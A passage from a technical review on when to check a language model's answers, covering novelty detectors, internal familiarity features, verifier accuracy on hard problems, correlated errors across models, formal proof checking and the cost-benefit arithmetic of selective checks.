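The matrix *S*⁻¹ gives more weight to distance in directions where familiar examples vary little. Suppose the examples have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, with no correlation. A query 3 units from the mean in the first direction then has a *d*² of 9, while a query 10 units from the mean in the second has a *d*² of 1.

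The Mahalanobis method treats the familiar data as one cloud centred on its mean. If the data forms two separate clusters, a query halfway between them can sit at the mean and get a distance of zero. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this by storing the familiar vectors and measuring the distance from *z* to the *k*-th closest of them. It needs more storage, and the operator has to choose *k*.

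Hofmann and colleagues compared these methods on another summariser trained on BBC articles. The table gives the AUROC for recognising foreign texts. The perplexity row uses the model's summaries, and the other rows use the input.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
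| Mahalanobis | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the distance methods recognised Reddit stories and dialogues as novel, which differ from news in obvious ways. News from other outlets was much harder to detect. With the threshold set to pass 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis score also passed 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD passed 13%.

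AP-OOD does better because it learns to give some tokens more weight instead of averaging them all equally. Hofmann and colleagues use two-token texts to show how equal averaging can fail. Each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each foreign text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the distance between averages can't separate them. AP-OOD's learned weights preserve the difference.

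Ren and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis score by subtracting the query's distance to a broad background set of web pages. The new score measures whether a text is closer to the familiar examples than to text in general. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, this raised the AUROC from 0.651 to 0.828.

### Classifiers trained on outsiders

If examples of foreign text are available, a developer can train a classifier to separate them from familiar text. Researchers call this outlier exposure when the set of foreign examples is large and varied. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on BBC articles and general web pages, and it recognised the CNN and Daily Mail articles as foreign with an AUROC of 0.997. The web pages probably included similar news, which would make this test easier than one using truly unexpected text.

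The weakness of this approach is that developers have to guess what the outsiders will look like. Hofmann and colleagues note that a large, varied set of outsiders may not exist, for example when a translation system serves a less widely spoken language. Success on one kind of outsider also may not carry over to another. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected the features of an image model that best separated one unfamiliar dataset from the familiar images. Using only those features improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of others.

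### Known and unknown names inside the model

Some language models compute a signal of whether a name is unfamiliar, without any added detector. In a 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku either answers a question about a person or declines. They worked with features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a sport or a famous person.

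Features for "can't answer" seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the model. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. This happened when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features were not suppressed, and the model apologised. When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

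The same mechanism can produce a confident error. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Several "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name was apparently enough to make the model answer, even though it could not recall a correct title.

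This account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only when they raised activity far above normal levels.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all questions. In their examples, this feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", so it can catch some names that only look familiar. It was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. These results don't help with an old name whose facts have changed.

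An internal signal that a query is novel does not always affect the model's answer. In the models Brzezinka studied, simple measures of internal activity separated famous from made-up names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. But in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and made-up athletes, the models declined to answer twice and hedged once. An operator with access to hidden states could still use such a signal to trigger closer checking, even when it doesn't change the model's answer.

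Novelty and difficulty may also share part of this mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model played a preschool child and refused to give the square root of 27. A feature for hard problems helped activate the "unknown answer" path. Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single prompt.

### What no detector can guarantee

A general-purpose detector has to learn from familiar examples alone, without knowing what foreign data will arrive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended their 2022 work on when this is possible. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given more and more familiar examples, approaches the performance of the best available detector for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

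It has been proved that no algorithm can tell familiar inputs from foreign ones for all possible data, because the two may overlap. The problem can remain even when they don't overlap, because any finite set of familiar examples leaves gaps, and a gap may contain either familiar inputs that have not appeared yet or foreign ones. The examples fit both possibilities, so they can't show which is true.

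Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that this second impossibility remains even with no restriction on the form of the detector and no fixed limit on the number of examples. They also showed that detection is possible if there is a minimum distance between familiar and foreign data, or if the two do not overlap and the density of at least one changes smoothly. If the familiar data also stays within a region of limited size, developers can say in advance how many examples they need for a given accuracy.

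These theorems rule out a detector that works on everything, but not one that works well in a particular deployment. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data often meets conditions like theirs. For text, though, a minimum distance is hard to count on. The titles *12 Angry Men* and *20 Angry Men* are nearly identical as strings, so a detector can separate them only if the model represents them differently.

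### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Li and colleagues object that many detectors do not measure novelty. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as novel. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the classifier to learn features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented dogs much like cats. Language models learn far more distinctions than this small classifier, but Li and colleagues argue that larger models and more data do not remove the mismatch between what these detectors measure and novelty.

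Even a perfect novelty score would identify only unusual queries, but a trigger has to identify wrong answers. Ren and colleagues measured the rank correlation between different scores and human ratings of summaries. On BBC articles, the correlation was only 0.015 for the novelty of the input and 0.256 for perplexity. When they added texts from other sources, these rose to 0.336 and 0.300, and combining perplexity with the novelty of the summary gave 0.415. Novelty therefore helped to separate the kinds of text the model summarized well from the kinds it summarized badly, but it barely helped to find bad summaries of familiar articles.

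A novelty score can also be useful when it misclassifies a text's origin. In the same paper's translation tests, none of the scores flagged legal texts as coming from outside the training domain. These texts shared many words with the training data, and the model translated them better than any other out-of-domain set. Flagging them would have used up checks on good translations.

Brzezinka found that the models' internal activity separated famous from made-up athletes almost perfectly at every model size, but accuracy depended strongly on size. Under a strict standard of five correct answers out of five, the four models, from smallest to largest, were reliable on 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a more lenient standard, which did not penalise answers that were cut short, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. The familiarity measures were no better than a simple measure of uncertainty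 about the first token at telling right from wrong answers about famous athletes.

### Using the same test to look for errors

One reply to this objection keeps the statistical test but changes the reference set. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses questions that the model answers correctly as the familiar data. The test then estimates whether a new question's scores look like those of the familiar questions.

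The method starts with a score for which higher values suggest an error, such as semantic entropy. If the calibration set contains *n* correctly answered questions, and *m* of them score at least as high as the new question, its conformal p-value is

*q* = (1 + *m*) / (1 + *n*).

With 999 calibration questions, 19 of which score at least as high, *q* is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A small *q* means such a score would be rare for a question the model answers correctly. The method computes a p-value for each of several scores, sorts the p-values and compares each with its own threshold. It flags the question if any p-value is low enough.

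With a large enough calibration set, the theory limits the share of correctly answered questions that the test flags, but not the share of problem questions it misses. The experiments combined four scores on four open models and allowed 10% false alarms. The test caught 82% to 91% of the problem questions on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but only 57% to 71% on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. Combining the scores mainly made results more consistent. For one DeepSeek model, the score that compares the wording of repeated answers caught 73% on CoQA when used alone, but only 45% on TriviaQA.

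These figures apply to questions rather than individual answers. A question counted as correct only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers shared enough words with a reference answer. The test also depends on its calibration questions resembling those asked in deployment, so queries unlike the calibration questions remain a problem.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two novelty detectors more directly. They treat the language model as a classifier that chooses each token from the whole vocabulary. Their more accurate detector estimates how far the hidden state would have to move before another token became the most likely choice. It averages this distance over likely alternatives and over the whole answer, and a short average distance suggests an error. On three reasoning benchmarks and two small models, its AUROC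 for detecting wrong answers was 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. The method needs only one answer and adds little time, but its advantage can shrink on benchmarks with very short answers.

The original detectors used the average hidden state over the training data, which is impractical to compute for a large language model. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a point calculated from the model's weights. The resulting score measures how close the model came to writing something else, which is a form of uncertainty, and no longer compares the query with earlier data. It can therefore find errors better than a pure novelty score, but like other uncertainty signals, it may miss errors the model makes confidently.

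### Looking things up when confidence is low

When the model lacks a fact, more reasoning is unlikely to supply it, but a search might. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tests PCC, a system that judges whether claims are true and uses two signals to decide when to search. The model's first verdict is the draft, and the search is the check.

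The first signal, certainty, is the difference between the total probability of tokens that mean "true" and the total probability of tokens that mean "false". If the two most likely tokens give the same verdict, the system sets certainty to 1, which can overstate confidence. For example, if "True" and "true" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, and several less likely tokens for "false" add up to 0.45, certainty is 1 although the difference is only 0.10.

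The second signal, consistency, comes from asking the model to explain the claim twice, once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false. For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model with solid knowledge mentions Canberra both times. Another language model estimates the probability that the explanations contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average of these probabilities. The system then chooses one of four actions:

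| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Give the verdict without searching |
| High | Low | Search for the point on which the explanations disagree most |
| Low | High | Identify the missing information, then search for it |
| Low | Low | Search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each round |

Wang and colleagues compared PCC with four other fact-checkers on three sets of claims. One of these, SAFE, splits a text into claims and searches for evidence on each. Another, FIRE, searches when the model's stated confidence is low. The scores below are for GPT-4o, and each is the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims. An F1 score is high only if the system finds most claims of a given kind and seldom mislabels others as that kind.

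| System | SciFact (scientific claims) | FELMWK (general knowledge) | HoVER (claims that combine several facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| FIRE | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| PCC | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Searching selectively did not reduce accuracy here, and PCC also scored higher than the two systems not shown. The gains were less consistent with other models. On false scientific claims, for example, PCC scored 0.53 with Mistral-7B, and FIRE scored 0.57.

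The systems differ in both when and how they search, so these results do not isolate the effect of the trigger. A separate comparison isolated it by giving PCC the same search module as FIRE, and PCC still scored higher. The evidence for matching the type of search to the type of doubt is mixed. When certainty was high and consistency low, targeted search beat repeated search on all three sets, for example by 0.67 to 0.55 on FELMWK. When certainty was low and consistency high, targeted search had the higher reported score on two sets, but the paper's discussion says repeated search did better on all three.

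PCC's signals are also imperfect measures of confidence. On HoVER with GPT-4o-mini, confidence differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. This was much better than the 39-point gap for stated confidence, but still large enough that many claims could get the wrong action.

PCC can still fail on an outdated claim that scores high on both certainty and consistency, such as one that names a former chief executive, because it would judge the claim without searching. The three sets of claims date from 2020 and 2023, before the release of GPT-4o, so the trial provides little evidence about such cases. An operator could cover many of them with a simple rule to search whenever the answer is likely to change over time, however confident the model is.

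## Whether checks still work on hard questions

A trigger that works well selects the answers most likely to be wrong, which are often also the hardest to judge. Premise 2 is that checks on those answers correct more errors than they introduce. This depends on whether a check can distinguish right answers from wrong ones on questions that were hard for the drafting model.

### What an acceptance is worth

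For a check that accepts or rejects answers, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the system changes only rejected answers, the share of wrong answers it fixes can't exceed the TNR, and the share of right answers it makes wrong can't exceed 1 − TPR.

These rates don't show how far to trust a single verdict, because that also depends on *p*, the share of drafts that were right before the check. By Bayes' rule,

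share of accepted answers that are right = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR)).

The table applies a check with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.7 to 1,000 easy queries and 1,000 hard ones.

| | Easy queries (90% of drafts right) | Hard queries (10% of drafts right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 270 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 96% | 23% |
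| Right answers rejected | 180 | 20 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 70 | 630 |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 28% | 97% |

The check is equally good in both columns, but on hard queries an accepted answer is much less likely to be right, and a rejected one is much more likely to be wrong. On very hard queries, a rejection is therefore a better reason to withhold or escalate an answer than an acceptance is to release it. Flagged queries may not be that hard, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 65% of the flagged answers were right, and 83% of those this check accepted would be right.

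A second check with the same error rates can help if its errors are independent of the first check's. The first check accepted 350 hard answers, of which 80 were right and 270 were wrong. An independent second check would accept 64 of the right ones and 81 of the wrong ones, raising the share of accepted answers that are right from 23% to 44%. But if the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, it accepts all 350 and the share stays at 23%.

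### How often models share their errors

Real pairs of models fall between these two cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

*a*₁*a*₂ + ρ √(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁) *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)).

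They asked 15 open models to judge fixed claims from five datasets and found that errors in the models' written verdicts had an average correlation of about 0.25. In the example above, where both rates are 0.3, that correlation raises the chance that both checks accept a wrong answer from 0.09 to 0.14. If verdicts on right answers are equally correlated, the second acceptance raises the share of right answers to 35% instead of 44%. Of the claims that both models in a pair accepted, up to 37% were false.

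Choosing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' hidden states with one kind of probe, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, largely because some models were much more accurate than others.

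An operator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In a method from Gorbett and colleagues, the operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the method misses the error.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks and found a clearer benefit from using different families. Checking improved answers most when the solver and verifier came from different families, and least when a model checked itself. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Gorbett and colleagues, by contrast, used claims from datasets, so no model had to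 judge its own reasoning. Together, the results suggest that a model shouldn't check its own answers, but that two outside checkers from different families are still far from independent.

Adding models has limited value when their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of φ is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some errors may reflect real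 ambiguity.

The same problem occurs in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

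Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had errors that were more alike, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

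A vote or cascade that releases one of the models' own answers can't be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, and all of them got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. A program compared the answers with a key, so errors in the key may explain some of the 17. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same 5.

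Pairwise correlations can't show how often all the models fail on the same question. For example, three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong together on as few as none of the questions or as many as a quarter. Chen also found that multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. Out of 79 graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 10 when they had to write their own answers, but there were none they all failed on when they could choose from a list.

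### How difficulty and strong drafts weaken a check

So far the two rates have stayed fixed while the share of right drafts changed, but in practice the rates also depend on the problem and on the model that wrote the draft. *Variation in Verification* measured both effects with 15 models, all open except GPT-4o, on 4,444 problems. The problems came from 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and problems with fewer right answers across all models counted as harder. Every model then judged a sample of every model's answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones where possible, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

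In all three fields, the models recognised right answers less often as problems got harder. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The proposed explanation is that a checking model tends to solve the problem itself and compare the results. On a hard problem, its own solution is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a right answer that differs from its own. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind, which makes it an important cause but leaves most of them unexplained.

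A model that checks a draft answer by solving the question itself and comparing the two answers can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the checking model always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every right answer. A wrong draft matches the checker's choice about half the time, so the check accepts about half the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its TPR and TNR, is about 0.25, against 0.5 for a coin toss. The balanced accuracy of checks on the hardest text-reasoning problems did fall below 0.5.

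By contrast, the strength of the drafting model had little effect on whether checkers recognised right answers, but a large effect on whether they caught wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If half of each model's drafts were right and the checker accepted every right one, an acceptance would raise the chance that a draft is right from 50% to 76% for the weaker model, but only to 55% for the stronger one.

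Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic mistakes or stop without giving an answer. Stronger models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. This is a problem for deployments that use a strong model for drafts and a cheaper one for checks, because the cheaper model is likely to miss this kind of error.

The study also measured how much accuracy rises when a system keeps only the answers that the check accepts. The gain was at most about 10 percentage points on very easy and very hard problems, and larger in between. Part of this pattern follows from Bayes' rule. With a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.7, the gain peaks at 24 points when 38% of answers are right. It falls to 6 points when 90% are right, because there are few errors to remove, and to 3 points when only 2% are right, because most accepted answers are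 still wrong. The TPR also falls on hard problems, which reduces the gain further.

Using GPT-4o instead of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the checker also helped most in the middle of the difficulty range. GPT-4o often couldn't solve the hardest problems either, so its verdicts on them were little better than the smaller model's. This is evidence against switching to a more expensive verifier whenever a problem looks hard, as one system described earlier did.

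Checks worked well on moderately easy problems with weaker drafts. On math problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time, GPT-4o's checks reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

Most of the models in this study do not reason at length before answering. Two that do, both from the Qwen3 family, showed the same fall in TPR on harder problems and also caught fewer wrong answers. Extended reasoning did not remove the effect of difficulty in these models.

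### Stronger checkers on harder mathematics

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report more hopeful results in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps, and 29 models then marked the same steps. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 56.2%. The weaker models failed mainly by accepting nearly every step.

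On all but a few problems, the three drafting models judged a larger share of their own solution steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that verifying is easier than solving. But the comparison is a weak test, because if 60% of the steps are right, a model that marks every step as right also judges 60% correctly. A model does better only if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. The result is still useful evidence for premise 2, because checks that reject more right answers than wrong ones will probably introduce more errors than they correct.

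Longer reasoning improved the checks. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned at its highest setting instead of its lowest, the harmonic mean of its true positive rate and true negative rate rose from 61.5% to 74.6%. But a majority vote of up to 16 short judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

Newer models still have this difficulty. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 expert-graded proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate courses to doctoral examinations. The table gives the rates for five models. The last two columns use Bayes' rule to show how likely a proof is to be correct if the model accepts it.

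| Checking model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are valid, if half of drafts are | Same, if one draft in ten is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 79% | 73% | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 61% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 39% | 61% | 15% |

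GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come close to the rates of 0.8 and 0.7 in the first example. Kong and colleagues made the test harder by choosing proofs on which repeated checks by another model gave different verdicts. The two models' rates would therefore probably be higher on ordinary proofs, but a trigger that looks for disagreement would flag proofs like the ones tested. Developers have also released stronger models since the tests in July 2026.

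Models that were better at writing proofs also rejected more flawed ones (a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 11 models on a subset of the problems), but they tended to accept fewer valid proofs. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission as a serious error. In *Variation in Verification*, by contrast, many wrongful rejections happened because the checker failed to solve the problem itself.

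A checker can also be right to reject an answer but give the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of flawed proofs, but the figure fell to 55% when its explanation also had to match the experts'. If a rejected answer goes back to the drafting model for repair, a wrong explanation may lead the model to change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

Kong and colleagues then trained their own checker on expert annotations and accepted a proof only if eight separate runs all approved it. On 94 proofs held out from training, requiring all eight approvals raised the share of flawed proofs rejected (TNR) from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted (TPR) only from 81% to 79%. Eight independent runs would all have approved only about 19% of valid proofs, so the runs must have agreed far more often than chance. That agreement meant fewer valid proofs were rejected, but it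 also let 15% of flawed ones through.

Repeated checks can be more useful when their instructions differ. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Olympiad proofs and found average balanced accuracies from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models sometimes repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap themselves without reporting it. Naik and colleagues therefore combined 12 runs using eight different prompts, some targeting particular kinds of error, and accepted a proof if at least eight runs approved it. This raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points. By contrast, a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by about 27 points because the model rejected many valid proofs.

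Other tests show real but uneven progress. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 accepted all 247 incorrect proofs, while GPT-5.2 accepted 12% of the incorrect proofs it was given. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of many such tests, reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems.

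A strict check may be more useful than a lenient one on hard queries. In *Checking the Checkers*, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. If one draft in ten is right, an answer that passes this check is right 77% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting right ones, and real errors may be harder to spot. Because such a check also rejects many right answers, it suits deployments that can send rejected answers to a person.

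### Tests and proof checkers

A unit test runs a program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. If the expected output is correct, a failed test shows that the program is wrong, no matter how hard the problem is.

A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because tests cover only some inputs. If a wrong program fails on a share *f* of possible inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss the error is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Fifty tests have a 0.5% chance of missing an error that affects 10% of inputs, but a 95% chance of missing one that affects 0.1%. Problem difficulty can change these odds by changing *f*. If strong models' programming errors are as subtle as their mathematical ones, many may affect only rare inputs.

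A proof checker such as Lean rejects effectively every invalid proof (its TNR is effectively 1), so every proof it accepts is valid, even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds. The system is less likely to find a proof for a harder problem, but any proof the checker accepts is just as trustworthy.

Formal checking has worked at the frontier of mathematics. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question had been open for about 90 years, and an internal AI system produced the proof. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, so trust in the formal theorem doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the argument. By contrast, GPT-5.5 accepted about a quarter of the flawed proofs of university-level problems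 in the test by Kong and colleagues.

The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may look like a familiar claim but mean something else, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, raises a related objection to OpenAI's result, arguing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof written in ordinary mathematical language. If Hansen is right, Lean's acceptance doesn't confirm the written argument, though this wouldn't make the formal theorem false. Hansen also proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking the wording of one important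 theorem.

Translation matters more for a deployed system that handles many hard questions without an expert. Suppose a model translates 95% of questions faithfully into Lean and proves a tenth of those, but mistakenly makes the other 5% much easier and proves them all. Out of 1,000 questions, 95 get a proof of the right statement and 50 get a proof of the wrong one. About a third of the accepted proofs are therefore for the wrong statement, even though Lean checked every proof correctly. This share grows as the original questions get harder, because the system proves fewer of the faithfully translated ones.

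Many questions have no formal standard to check answers against. A program can check the dates in a legal answer or the arithmetic in a medical dose, but not whether a court would accept an argument or whether a treatment suits a patient. Checking with more models is a poor substitute because models can make the same errors, as they did on Colombian law. A stronger check on these questions usually requires reliable documents or a qualified person.

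## Whether selective checking is the best use of the budget

Reliable documents and qualified people cost money that an operator could spend in other ways. Premise 3 is that none of these alternatives is better than selective checking. Comparing them first requires working out when a single check is worth running.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong (the previous section used *p* for the share that is right). The fix rate *f* is the share of wrong drafts that the check turns right, and the flip rate *h* is the share of right drafts that it turns wrong. On average, one check removes *pf* errors and adds (1 − *p*)*h*. If checks are free and all errors are equally bad, a check pays when *pf* is larger than (1 − *p*)*h*, which is the same as

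*p* > *h* / (*f* + *h*).

In the example of 1,000 answers, the check fixed half of the wrong drafts and broke a tenth of the right ones. The break-even error rate is therefore 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%, which lies between the error rates of the flagged answers (35%) and the others (4%). A free check that never breaks a right answer has a break-even error rate of zero and is worth running on every answer.

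The rule applies to each answer, not only to a flagged group's average. A group that is wrong 35% of the time may contain some answers with a 60% chance of being wrong and others with a 10% chance. Checking the 10% answers adds errors, even though checking the whole group reduces them. At the best threshold, an answer that only just qualifies for checking has a 17% chance of being wrong.

Checks also cost something. If *c* is the cost of a check as a fraction of the harm from one wrong answer, the rule becomes

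*p* > (*h* + *c*) / (*f* + *h*).

If avoiding one wrong answer is worth 20 checks, *c* is 0.05 and the break-even point rises from 17% to 25%. In the example, 200 checks removed a net 22 errors, so they were worthwhile only if avoiding one error was worth at least about nine checks.

An error that the check introduces may also do more or less harm than one it repairs. If it does *B* times as much harm, *Bh* replaces *h* in the rule. With free checks and a *B* of 3, the break-even point in the example is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, so the flagged answers, at 35%, are no longer worth checking. If both harms grow in proportion, *B* stays the same and *c* shrinks, because the check costs less relative to the harm. The break-even point then falls, but never below its value for free checks. Even for an important query, a fallible check can therefore do more harm than good if the draft was very probably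 right.

### Why the hardest queries are poor candidates

Checks are less effective on hard problems, so *f* tends to fall as *p* rises. This weakens the rule's apparent case for checking the queries the model is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the check solves the question again, with the same chance of success as the first attempt, and recognises a better answer 80% of the time. Then *f* is 0.8(1 − *p*). The table keeps *h* at 0.1.

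| Chance that the draft is wrong | Errors fixed per 100 checks | Errors introduced per 100 checks | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 9.5 | −5.7 |
| 30% | 16.8 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 55% | 19.8 | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Checking helps most on queries that are hard but solvable. If each check costs a tenth of the harm from a wrong answer, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is between about 30% and 82%. Above that range, the system would do better to use a stronger check or withhold the answer than to have the same model try again.

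A trigger can learn this pattern from examples. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, built one for FinQA, a benchmark of questions about company financial reports. After each draft, the system has three options. It can release the draft, run a light check that corrects only obvious slips such as a figure copied from the wrong year, or run a costly check. The costly check solves the question without seeing the draft, does the arithmetic with a calculator and then compares the two answers. Jenq and Shen ran all three options on the training questions and labelled each question with the option that gave the highest value of

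correct − λ × cost in tokens,

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and λ sets the price of a token. If no check can repair a draft, all three options score 0 for correctness, so the label is the cheapest option, release. The label is also release if the draft was already right. The trigger therefore learns to call a check only where a check changes the outcome at an acceptable price. The formula treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

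Jenq and Shen tested six models, the strongest of them GPT-5.4, and had each model check its own drafts. For all six, selective checking gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than treating every question the same way. Sometimes it matched or beat running the check that uses more tokens on every question. Every model also made some errors that neither check could repair. The comparison somewhat favours the triggers, because Jenq and Shen trained many versions and kept those that did best on the test questions. They also compared only different amounts of checking, so the results can't show whether the tokens would have helped more if used for something else.

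### Spreading extra attempts across queries

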